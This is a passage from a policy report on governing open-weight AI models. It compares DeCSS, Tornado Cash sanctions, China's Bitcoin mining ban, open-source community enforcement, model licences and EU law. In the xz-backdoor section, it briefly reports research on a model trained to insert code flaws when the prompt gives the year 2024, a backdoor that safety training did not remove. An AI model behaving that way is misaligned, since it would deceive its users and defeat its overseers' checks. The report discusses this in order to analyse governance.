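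The exclusion also helps explain why Washington could act so quickly against Anthropic in June 2026. If the company had posted Fable 5's weights for anyone to copy, they would ordinarily have fallen outside the regulations the Commerce Department used.

### A program for unlocking DVDs

Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, and the licence barred manufacturers from letting customers make copies. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption. One of them had found a key left unprotected in a commercial player. Johansen said he wanted to watch films on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player.

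The studios and the licensing body, rather than governments, brought most of the cases, relying in part on a 1998 American law against tools for breaking copy protection. In January 2000 a New York judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS off its website. Its publisher, Eric Corley, obeyed, but he linked to other sites that carried the program and urged readers to set up more. By the time of the trial there were hundreds of these sites. Kaplan compared the program to a contagious disease, which doctors cannot stop by treating the first patient. He still banned Corley from posting copies or knowingly linking to them.

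An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It agreed that code is speech but held that Congress may restrict what code does when someone runs it, which gave code less protection than the judges in Bernstein had.

The licensing body had won a separate injunction in California by arguing that DeCSS revealed its trade secrets. In 2004 an appeals court reversed the injunction because so many people had published the program that its contents were no longer secret. Protesters had printed the code on T-shirts, and one mathematician had found a prime number whose digits contained it. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, and two courts acquitted him in 2003.

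Software that unlocks DVDs is still easy to find. VLC, a free media player started by French students, includes its own code for unlocking them. Companies have had more trouble selling such software. 321 Studios, which sold a DVD-copying program to ordinary customers, closed in 2004 after losing in court, and RealNetworks withdrew a similar product after an injunction in 2009. DVD sales kept growing for several years after DeCSS appeared. This suggests either that DeCSS did the studios little harm or that most customers would not go looking for it, but the sales figures cannot show which.

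### Sanctions on software that nobody owned

The US Treasury went further in August 2022, when it put a piece of software on the sanctions list it uses for drug cartels and arms dealers. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public ledger of payments that thousands of computers maintain together and that can also run programs. Anyone can look up every payment on Ethereum. Tornado Cash hides the trail by pooling deposits:

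1. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and keeps a secret code.
2. Other users deposit the same amount, so the deposits look alike.
3. The user later proves, without revealing which deposit was theirs, that they hold a valid code, and withdraws the money to a new address.

An observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit if a thousand deposits are waiting in the pool, but a one-in-nine chance if only nine are. The protection depends on the number of other users as well as on the mathematics.

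The developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash gave up the power to change it in 2020, so nobody could switch it off. According to the US Treasury, criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

That figure is disputed. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that estimated that about 70 percent of the volume before the sanctions was lawful.

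The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, and the people and firms around the program reacted within days. Its main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked its addresses, and major wallet programs disabled access or showed warnings. Ethermine, a large operator that added payments to the Ethereum ledger, stopped handling Tornado Cash transactions. Many users relied on relayers, who are paid to send withdrawals so that the new address does not need money for fees. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an audit of Ethereum records up to August 2026 by the data company Bitquery, found that three of the largest relayers stopped within days and that seven of the ten biggest never returned.

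### How far use fell

Several groups used the public ledger to measure the effect of the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares weekly use of the Ethereum version before and after the sanctions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) also covers two smaller blockchains. The earliest figures are in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), which covers less than two months after the announcement.

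| Study | Measure | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits, to 1 October 2022 | 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly transactions on Ethereum, to December 2023 | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | More than 90% within a month |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on the main version | 97% |
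| Bitquery | Deposits on Ethereum | About 90% within two months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. Brownworth and colleagues averaged over a period that began in January 2020, when few people used the service, so their baseline is low. Cristodaro and colleagues report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions. That cannot be right, because it would add up to over 500,000 deposits by August 2022, and their own table counts about 202,000 up to June 2025. Bitquery's quarterly totals show that deposits fell 87 percent, from 22,498 in the last full quarter before the sanctions to 3,004 in the last quarter of 2022.

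The studies also differ on what happened to the money left in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues found that balances kept falling. In the other three long-run datasets, balances rose after an initial rush to withdraw. Bitquery's figures show a drop from about 214,000 ether in June 2022 to 88,000 in September, then a rise to 146,000 by March 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the one for the largest deposits eventually held more than before, so the program still offered some privacy to those who kept using it.

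Each payment also had to be recorded on the ledger, and on Ethereum, specialised firms called block builders choose which payments to include. Brownworth and colleagues found that these firms did not all shut out Tornado Cash. Some large builders began to refuse its transactions after a judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and from then on two builders produced more than half of the blocks that contained them. Builders who accepted the transactions earned lower fees on those blocks, so the researchers attribute their choice to principle rather than money.

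### The courts and the return of the money

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. Sanctions law lets the government block property, and the court held that nobody can own a program that nobody can change or withhold from others. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end three months later, saw little recovery, but Bitquery's longer record shows a sharp one. In April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, deposits rose by about two-thirds and the number of depositing wallets more than doubled. July 2026 was the busiest month in the program's history, with 11,419 deposits. Almost two-thirds of those were of the smallest size and together made up less than 1 percent of the money deposited. About a third fewer wallets use the service than before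 the sanctions, and the hundred largest depositors supply 42 percent of the ether, up from 24 percent. On 23 July, a hacker who had robbed the trading service Drift put $44 million through the program in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*.

Prosecutors pursued the developers separately. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering. The program kept running, so Hu and Rong use it as an example of an "incapacitation gap". According to Bitquery, it received 5,057 deposits in the quarter of his conviction, more than in any earlier full quarter under sanctions.

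In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reported in March 2026 that prosecutors wanted to retry him on both charges in October. On 9 April Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Storm's request for an acquittal on the money-transmitting charge, and did not rule that day.

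At that hearing she asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The government argues that Storm updated the service and collected millions in fees while he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it. This distinction would make publishing a program much safer for open-source authors than maintaining it.

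### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 campaign against Bitcoin mining targeted computers rather than code. Miners compete to solve puzzles with specialised computers, and the winner adds the next block of payments to the ledger and earns new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about three-quarters of the network's computing power in September 2019 and still had 44 percent in May 2021.

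In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and the provinces with the most mines carried it out. Sichuan, for example, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites. Mines are easy to find because they use so much electricity. By July the Cambridge estimate of China's share of the network's computing power was zero, and the network's total computing power had fallen by about half.

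Bitcoin kept working because its software adjusts to the number of machines. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, it resets the difficulty of the puzzles so that a block takes about ten minutes. If half the machines disappear, blocks take 20 minutes until the next reset and then ten again. In early July 2021 the difficulty fell by 28 percent, the largest drop up to that point.

Many owners shipped their machines abroad. Between April and August 2021 the American share of the network's computing power rose from 17 to 35 percent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. So many miners arrived in Kazakhstan that they contributed to power shortages, and the government there cut off their electricity. By the end of the year the network had recovered all its lost computing power. The Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share was back above 20 percent that September, and they suspect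 that many miners had never left and had been hiding their location.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining largely achieved its domestic aims for a time, since the big mines closed and the power went to other customers. But it failed within about six months as a way to reduce mining worldwide.

### Why companies gave way and copies did not

A court order binds the person who receives it, but anyone else with a complete copy of the program can still run it. When courts ordered people to take down DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, others posted more copies in protest. Companies are easier to pressure because they have customers, bank accounts and lawyers, and they often give up a small line of business before a court has decided whether the law requires it.

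This caution spreads across borders. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use of Tornado Cash fell almost as steeply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, the two smaller blockchains, although both have weaker ties to the United States. They suggest this happened because the main wallet programs apply the same compliance checks on every network. A government that controls the convenient way to use a program can therefore affect people far outside its territory.

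Most of the users who left Tornado Cash after the sanctions were probably law-abiding. By Wu and Bear's count, about 14 percent of depositors before the sanctions had got their money from a mainstream exchange, which checks its customers' identities, compared with fewer than 3 percent afterwards. They also cite a 2025 study in which attackers still used the program in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents. Many ordinary users moved to Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of stolen funds. Its share of activity on Ethereum's privacy services grew from 13 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025. The nine-tenths fall in use of Tornado Cash is therefore poor evidence that harm fell by as much.

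Governments prosecuted a few authors, and courts cleared some of them. None of the prosecutions ended the use of the software. They may have discouraged other people from writing such programs, but counts of deposits and downloads cannot measure that effect.

### Large models need expensive machines

PGP and DeCSS ran on any home computer, and Tornado Cash runs on machines that other people maintain. But a large AI model needs enough fast memory to hold its weights. The minimum in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. The table assumes the weights are heavily compressed, to 4 bits each, and leaves out the extra memory the model needs while running.

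| Model | Memory for the weights | What could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A 27-billion-weight model | 13.5 GB | A small desktop computer |
| Covenant-72B | 36 GB | Two high-end gaming cards |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion weights | 336 GB | Eleven 32 GB gaming cards, or five Nvidia H100s |

Five H100s cost about $150,000 in 2025. That year Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. It could run a compressed DeepSeek V3 for one person, but far too slowly to serve many customers. Most people who use the largest open models therefore rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model. These companies are intermediaries, like Tornado Cash's websites and relayers, and several current proposals would require them to check what they host and for whom.

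Pressure on hosts would affect determined misusers less than the sanctions affected Tornado Cash, because the mixer protected each user less well as others left, whereas a model works equally well however many people use it. One country's rules would also not be enough if hosts could move. After the mining ban, owners quickly shipped their machines to places where electricity was cheap and the law allowed them, and a customer renting chips over the internet would not have to ship anything. Hu and Rong add that online markets such as Akash and io.net already let anyone rent out graphics chips to anyone else, with software matching the two sides instead of a contract.

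Governments have no such hold over smaller models, because people can run them on their own computers. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed model with 27 billion weights running on a Mac Mini, which no cloud provider or regulator would notice. Better compression and design make models of that size more capable each year, so the group of models that only a company can conveniently run keeps changing. A government that relied on hosts would have to check regularly which dangerous abilities had become available in models that people can run at home.

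## How do open-source communities make and enforce their own rules?

Large open-source software projects have thousands of contributors in dozens of countries, few of whom have signed a contract with one another. They still agree on rules and punish people who break them, usually by rejecting their changes, refusing them use of the project's name, or excluding them from the project. This works on people who want to keep taking part, but much less well on those who only want a copy of an AI model.

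### Who decides, and what they can refuse

A maintainer is a developer with authority over the official version of a program or part of it. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones, has hundreds of maintainers. A contributor emails a proposed change, called a patch, to the maintainer of the relevant part. If that maintainer accepts the patch, it passes up to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and decides what enters the main version. Maintainers enforce the rules by refusing patches that break them. Refusal can be expensive for a company, which then has to maintain its changes alone and refit them to each new release.

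Many projects also have a foundation, a non-profit organisation whose board controls the project's money, servers and trademarks and can withdraw any of them. In 2006 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told the volunteers behind Debian, a Linux-based operating system, that they could not call their modified version Firefox without Mozilla's approval. Debian renamed the browser Iceweasel and distributed it under that name for about ten years.

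Open-source licences rest on copyright, so the people who wrote the code decide whether to enforce them. The GNU General Public License, which covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code. Violators lose their permission to copy the program, and the authors can sue. In 2004 a Munich court barred the router maker Sitecom from distributing Linux code in breach of the licence. Communities sometimes also discipline members over how they enforce a licence. In 2016 the team behind Netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, suspended a member over the way he was pursuing companies for violations.

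Codes of conduct cover how contributors treat each other. The Linux kernel adopted one in 2018. A committee hears complaints, and the Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, approves any ban. In November 2024 the committee found that the developer of the bcachefs file system had broken the code of conduct in a message to another contributor, and Torvalds accepted none of the bcachefs developer's changes for one release cycle. After further disputes Torvalds dropped bcachefs from the kernel in 2025, and its developer now distributes it separately.

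The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards that let computers from different manufacturers communicate. Anyone may join its mailing lists, and it has no formal membership, so it cannot count votes. Instead, the chairs of each working group judge whether there is "rough consensus", meaning that the group has addressed every serious objection, even if the objector is not satisfied. People who think the chairs judged wrongly can appeal. The IETF cannot fine a company for ignoring a standard, but the company's products may then not work with those of others.

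The pressure to follow a standard disappears when a company can gain by ignoring it on its own. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated programs should not visit. The IETF's 2022 standard for the file warns that it does not control access, and publishers have accused several AI companies of collecting the listed pages anyway.

Coordinated disclosure is the custom for handling security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and they agree on a publication date, often within 90 days, so that a fix is ready first. The finder decides whom to tell and when, and can enforce the custom by telling an unreliable project later than the others. In 2017 OpenBSD, a free operating system, released its fix for a serious Wi-Fi flaw weeks before other projects did, with the finder's reluctant consent. The finder worried that attackers could have learned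 of the flaw from the early fix, and said he would notify OpenBSD closer to the publication date in future.

Disclosure helps only if users install the fix. Whoever releases an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the flawed one will keep it.

### Ostrom's conditions for sharing a resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fishing grounds, forests and irrigation canals. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users would ruin a shared resource unless an outsider imposed rules. Ostrom compared groups that had sustained their resources, sometimes for centuries, with groups that had failed, and in 1990 she listed eight conditions that the successful groups tended to meet.

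She restated the conditions in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), which included a check by her student Michael Cox. Of 33 papers that had tested the conditions, 24 supported them moderately or strongly, four were neutral and five went against them. The table applies the conditions to a well-run software project and to published weights.

| Ostrom's condition | Software project | Published weights |
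|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Holds: anyone can read the code, but only maintainers can change the official version | Fails: everyone with a copy has full use of it |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | In part: contributors gain influence, but many users give nothing | Fails: a downloader owes nothing |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | In part: a leader often decides | Fails: the releaser alone writes the licence |
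| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Holds: reviewers read each change | Fails: nobody sees private use |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Holds: from a refused patch to a ban | Only on hosting sites |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Holds: mailing lists and committees | In part: public complaints |
| Governments let the group make its own rules | Mostly holds, within sanctions and other law | Mostly holds, but there is no group |
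| Small groups nested in larger ones | Holds in large projects | Fails |

Ostrom and the political scientist Edella Schlager divided ownership into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. The right to exclude matters most. In a set of coastal fisheries, fishers who had the first three rights could organise themselves, but those who could also exclude outsiders regulated their fishing better and invested more. The right to sell mattered less. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 under its MIT licence may use, change and sell it, but cannot stop others from doing the same.

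Morrow and Hull, whom Ostrom cites, proposed adding a requirement that users be able to defend the boundary in practice. In one community beside the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, almost 80 percent of farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its limits, although those limits appeared on many maps.

Developers who publish weights also lack a motive for self-restraint that fishers have. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone, so fishers have reason to watch each other. Copying a model does not make it work any worse. If someone uses it for fraud, the victims are usually strangers to the developers, and the developers lose nothing that a community rule would have prevented.

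### What keeps a project going

Ostrom based her conditions on villages and harbours. Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, used her framework to study software. They classified all 174,333 projects that were on SourceForge in 2009, when it was the largest hosting site for open-source software. They counted a project as successful if it had made at least three useful releases over six months or more.

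| Outcome by 2009 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before the first release | 67,126 | 39% |
| Abandoned after the first release | 53,450 | 31% |
| Successful | 24,899 | 14% |
| Too early to tell | 28,858 | 17% |

*Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons* (Schweik, 2013) reports a survey sent to the administrators of 50,000 projects, which drew 1,403 usable replies, a response rate below 3 percent. Successful and abandoned projects alike mostly had a "benevolent dictator", a leader who makes the main decisions. That goes against Ostrom's third condition, although most projects had only one to three developers and so hardly needed a vote. Larger teams had somewhat more formal rules, but the book calls this evidence limited because very few teams had ten or more developers.

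Many projects had rules that their members did not recognise as rules. The software that stores a project's code also controls who can change it, and programmers who worked within those permissions often told Schweik and English that they had no rules for working together. Leaders had a reason to make few formal demands. The programmer Eric Raymond had argued that each extra step between a volunteer and an accepted patch drives some volunteers away. A project that added safety checks might therefore lose contributors to one that did not.

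A statistical model built from the survey and the site's data correctly sorted 448 of 500 released projects into successful and abandoned ones. The strongest predictors were downloads, error reports, leadership and help from people outside the formal team. Projects could succeed without their developers meeting in person. In 99 of the 190 successful projects with several developers, the developers worked from different continents, and many had rarely or never met.

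Schweik and English conclude that larger communities help open-source projects, contrary to Mancur Olson's view that large groups do too little. But they count a project as successful if it keeps producing software, which a few people can do while thousands of others use the result for free. An agreement not to strip safeguards from a model works only if nearly everyone complies, so we can learn little from their evidence about whether scattered developers could keep such a rule.

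### A banned university

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers deliberately faulty patches to test whether reviewers would catch them. They used false names, according to a timeline that Kees Cook (2021) of the Technical Advisory Board posted to the kernel mailing list. The board later found that none of these patches had entered the main kernel, as TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported.

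In April 2021 the Linux kernel received another set of poor patches from the University of Minnesota. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, assumed they were also deliberately faulty and banned the whole university from contributing. The report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, summarised in LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), distinguishes deliberately faulty patches from accidentally faulty ones. A commenter on the LWN article questioned whether one maintainer should have the power to ban a university.

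The ban also created a good deal of work for the community. The board and 85 developers checked 435 changes that people at the university had contributed over the years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and 25 had already been fixed. The other 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group or were removed at their author's request.

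The university apologised, and the researchers withdrew their paper on the experiment. The board wanted the university to regain the community's trust by having an experienced developer check its patches before it submitted them. The board could set terms because the university wanted its staff and students to work on Linux again and had a reputation to protect.

The Linux Technical Advisory Board had traced contributions mainly through email addresses, so it could miss people who used private accounts. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that the board had missed a visiting student who sent four patches from a private Gmail account.

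### Removed maintainers and a patient impostor

In October 2024 Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the kernel's list of maintainers. He cited only "compliance requirements". Torvalds refused to reverse the change, and another senior developer later explained that lawyers had advised against keeping maintainers who worked for companies under American sanctions. The removed developers had broken no project rule, and they could return if they documented that the restrictions did not apply to them.

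The removed maintainers lost their authority over the official version of the Linux kernel, but its licence still let them use and modify the code. Russia's digital ministry announced plans for a separate Linux community. A community can therefore enforce a government's rules as well as its own, particularly when its leaders and its foundation are within that government's jurisdiction.

The xz case, earlier in 2024, involved someone who had followed the rules for years. XZ Utils is a small compression program included in most Linux systems, and one unpaid volunteer maintained it. An account called Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, probably false ones, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share the work. He gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases.

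In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. The code was already in test versions of Debian and Fedora when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. The affected systems went back to older versions within days. GitHub, the company hosting the project, blocked access to it and suspended the accounts of both Jia Tan and the original maintainer, whom Jia Tan had deceived. The original maintainer later regained control and published a clean version. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

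Friedman and Resnick proved that making newcomers earn trust is the best general defence against people who can change names freely. Jia Tan earned that trust at XZ Utils with more than two years of honest work, which a state or a well-funded criminal group could easily sustain. The community responded very quickly once someone found the backdoor, but the discovery was largely luck.

Open-source developers often argue that flaws rarely go unnoticed in code that many people read. Part of the xz backdoor was in compressed test files, where readers were unlikely to look. Published model weights are even harder to inspect, because nobody can read them like code. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

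### Licences that travel with a model

Some developers try to control how people use their models through the licence. In 2022, an international group of researchers released the language model BLOOM under a "responsible AI licence" that banned uses such as giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who shared a modified version had to include the same bans. Meta's Llama licences also ban certain uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept such terms because its definition rules out restrictions on what people use a program for.

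Whoever releases a model can end the licence of a user who breaches the licence terms, and can sue. But copyright may not protect the model's weights, because a computer calculates them, and courts have not settled the question. A suit could also rest on a contract, which binds only people who accepted it. The releaser may never learn of the breach, because a user running a private copy has no reason to report it.

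Two studies from 2025 suggest that developers often drop licence terms when they modify models or build applications on them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that modified versions tended to carry looser licences than their parents, often in breach of the parent's terms. Jewitt and colleagues, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into applications and found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of these transitions.

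Terms that one developer drops do not come back in later copies. If 35.5 percent of developers dropped them at each of three successive steps, about 27 percent of the final products would still carry them:

0.645 × 0.645 × 0.645 ≈ 0.27

The study did not measure such chains, so the figure is only an illustration. Some of these developers probably never read the licence, like the farmers in Guatemala who had never heard of the reserve. Others may have assumed nobody would check.

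Open-source communities enforce norms about credit more effectively, as Rio de Janeiro's admission in its dispute with Nex-AGI suggests. Anyone could compare the published weights at issue, and the city had a reputation to protect. A pseudonymous account that sells a model for making fake pornography meets neither condition.

### Votes and automatic rules in training networks

Networks that train models over the internet can enforce rules through software, without asking a maintainer. Their main problem is cheating, because they pay for work. Suppose a network averages ten participants' changes to one weight. If nine send 0.08 and the tenth sends 100, the average is about 10, and one participant has ruined the update. Long cites a proof that no simple averaging method can withstand this. Better methods discard values far from the rest, which slows training. One method he describes tolerates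 up to about 9 percent malicious participants, but only when each participant holds the whole model.

Software can enforce such a rule by comparing one number with others, but it has no similar way to check whether someone will use the finished model for fraud.

Long's proposal would also restore the ability to exclude users. Participants would earn transferable credentials in proportion to the computation they contributed, and only people with credentials could use the model. If a company could extract the weights and run the model more cheaply in one data centre, the credentials would lose their value and few people would help train the model. Long's standard is that extracting the model must require more computation than training it from scratch.

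Some networks also let their members vote, usually in proportion to the tokens they own. Hu and Rong list the familiar weaknesses: rich holders dominate, few people vote and those without tokens have no say. An attacker can also take over the voting, as happened at Tornado Cash. No one could control its payment pools, but token holders could still vote on matters such as its treasury. In May 2023 an attacker persuaded them to approve a proposal containing hidden code, then used the code to create about 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate ones, and took control. The attacker then proposed returning control, and the proposal passed.

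### Governing through the protocol

Hu and Rong want to rely on software much more broadly to govern AI systems with an accountability or incapacitation gap. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs something people can already do, as a speed limit governs driving. A constitutive rule creates the activity, as the rules of chess define what counts as a move, so a player who ignores them is no longer playing chess.

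A protocol, the set of technical rules by which programs interact, can work the second way. Hu and Rong compare it to the barrier down the middle of a motorway, which stops a car whether or not the driver knows the law. They describe two early draft standards for AI agents on the Ethereum ledger:

- ERC-8004 sets up registers of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. Other agents cannot find an unregistered agent through them, and it cannot build a reputation there.
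- ERC-8183 holds a payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. An optional addition blocks the payment if the agent's reputation is too low.

Hu and Rong argue that in ordinary law a parliament authorises the rules that engineers build into things, such as the requirement for fire exits, but no parliament authorises a global protocol. They therefore set four conditions for governing by protocol. A protocol must be legitimate, meaning that there is a justified claim to make rules for the people it affects. It must be contestable, so that people can challenge and change it. It must be transparent, with plain explanations of its effects as well as public code. Finally, nobody, including designers and rich token holders, may have arbitrary power over others.

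Existing protocols have trouble meeting these conditions. The Tornado Cash vote wasn't transparent enough, because voters missed what the code could do even though it was public. The vote also briefly gave one person arbitrary power.

In 2016 the Ethereum community changed rules that were supposed to be unchangeable, and those who disagreed left with a complete copy of the ledger. That June a thief took ether worth more than $50 million from an investment fund that ran entirely on Ethereum software. In an informal poll, more than 85 percent of the votes favoured returning the money, but the votes cast represented only about a twentieth of all ether. In July most operators switched to new software that reversed the theft. Some refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the ledger, and they kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

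The motorway comparison fails at the same point, because a barrier works only when drivers have no second road, and anyone can start another network without one. Hu and Rong admit that agents may move to laxer networks. They consider this problem easier to handle because the people who build the underlying systems, such as the makers of secure chips and the developers of major ledgers, are few and known. But ordinary law can already reach these people and companies. Hu and Rong accept that policy would still be needed further up the chain, so much of their proposal amounts to regulating suppliers.

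The draft standards would also need to stop an agent with a bad reputation from registering again under a new name, a long-standing problem wherever new pseudonyms are free. Protocol rules are most likely to work when an agent needs something only the protocol provides, such as payment from other agents. They do not affect a model that runs on a private computer and never connects to the network.

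### Does a foundation's signature bind anyone else?

In November 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. Its nine principles include working to prevent the spread of malicious software. Companies and non-profit groups could sign it alongside governments, and more than a thousand organisations now support it. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not. The Paris Call creates no legal obligations and provides for no inspections or penalties.

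A foundation that signs such a pledge can promise how it will use its own staff, money, servers and trademarks. Most contributors are neither its employees nor its members and have not authorised it to make promises for them, so a volunteer who publishes attack software the next day has not broken the pledge.

The foundation and its maintainers could make the pledge a condition for taking part. Linux already does this for copyright. Since 2004, contributors have had to add a line to every patch certifying their right to submit it, and maintainers refuse patches without one. The rule binds contributors because each accepts it personally and needs a maintainer to accept their patches. But it covers only what they send to that project, and someone acting in bad faith, as Jia Tan did, would presumably sign anyway.

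### Community rules and treaties compared

| | Treaty | Open-source community |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A state agrees, and its law then binds residents who object | Each person accepts the rules by taking part |
| Monitoring | Declarations and inspections, sometimes of private sites | Anyone can examine public work, but nobody can inspect private copies |
| Sanction | Fines and prison under national law, trade measures between states | Refusal, suspension or a ban |
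| Exit | A state gives notice, but its residents remain under its law | Anyone can leave at once and take a copy |

Open-source communities can act across borders without waiting for governments. The xz backdoor disappeared from affected systems within days in every country where people used them, without proof of a crime or an agreement between states. A treaty works better on people who do not want to cooperate. Carol Anne Bond had never agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but prosecutors could still charge her under the law that implemented it.

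A community's strongest penalty is exclusion, but an excluded person can still copy the code and start a rival version, called a fork. The ability to fork also restrains leaders. In late 2014, developers unhappy with the company that controlled Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software, started a fork called io.js. The two projects merged in 2015 under a new foundation with more open rules. The company would have had less reason to compromise if it had been able to prevent the fork.

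Whether a ban deters someone depends on what they would lose by leaving the project. Suppose a company can gain 8 by breaking a project's rule, and other people's maintenance of its code is worth 5 to it in each release. Two releases after a ban, the company has lost 10, more than it gained. Forking Linux is legal, but the fork's owners would have to copy or replace the work of about 2,000 developers for every release, so few companies try it.

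A ban has little effect on someone who uses an open-weight model. They lose only an account on a hosting site, which they can replace for free, and they can still download any better version the releaser publishes.

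## Who can be made answerable in the community's place?

Excluding someone from a project has little effect if they only want a copy of a model, so governments look for a connected person or company they can locate and penalize. The candidates are foundations that look after open-source software, developers who change a model heavily, sites that host models, companies that rent out computers, and businesses that build products on open models. European law already puts duties on foundations and on developers who heavily modify models. In the United States, debate between July and November 2026 was mostly about the hosting sites.

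### Foundations as stewards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, sets security rules for nearly all products that contain software. Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, who must design products securely, repair flaws for years after the sale and warn the authorities when attackers exploit one. Much open-source software has no manufacturer, because the people who write it sell nothing. EU lawmakers therefore created the "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. The Linux Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation, which look after software that thousands of companies use, are likely examples.

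A steward must write down a security policy, hand over documents when regulators ask, and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop. Regulators can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine the steward. A manufacturer that breaks its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

XZ Utils, the compression program with the hidden backdoor, would have had no steward if the Act had applied at the time, because a steward must be an organisation and one unpaid volunteer maintained the program. The Act would have placed no duties on the volunteer. A company that sold a product containing XZ Utils would have been responsible for that component, because manufacturers must check the open-source components they use and report any flaws they find to the maintainers.

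The Act does less about AI models. It defines software as computer code, which may not include a file of weights. Also, a foundation can answer only for what it maintains. PyTorch, the toolkit most AI researchers use to train models, belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. Regulators could make that foundation deal with a security flaw in PyTorch, but the foundation doesn't control the models that other people train with the toolkit.

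### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the party that answers for a model is its "provider", meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the Act exempts providers of open models from the documentation and from informing other companies, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary. The exemption does not cover models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

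Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open if it bans commercial use or makes some commercial users ask for separate permission. The MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2 has no such conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that earn large sums by reselling access to the model to make a separate agreement, so K3 would probably not get the relief given to open models.

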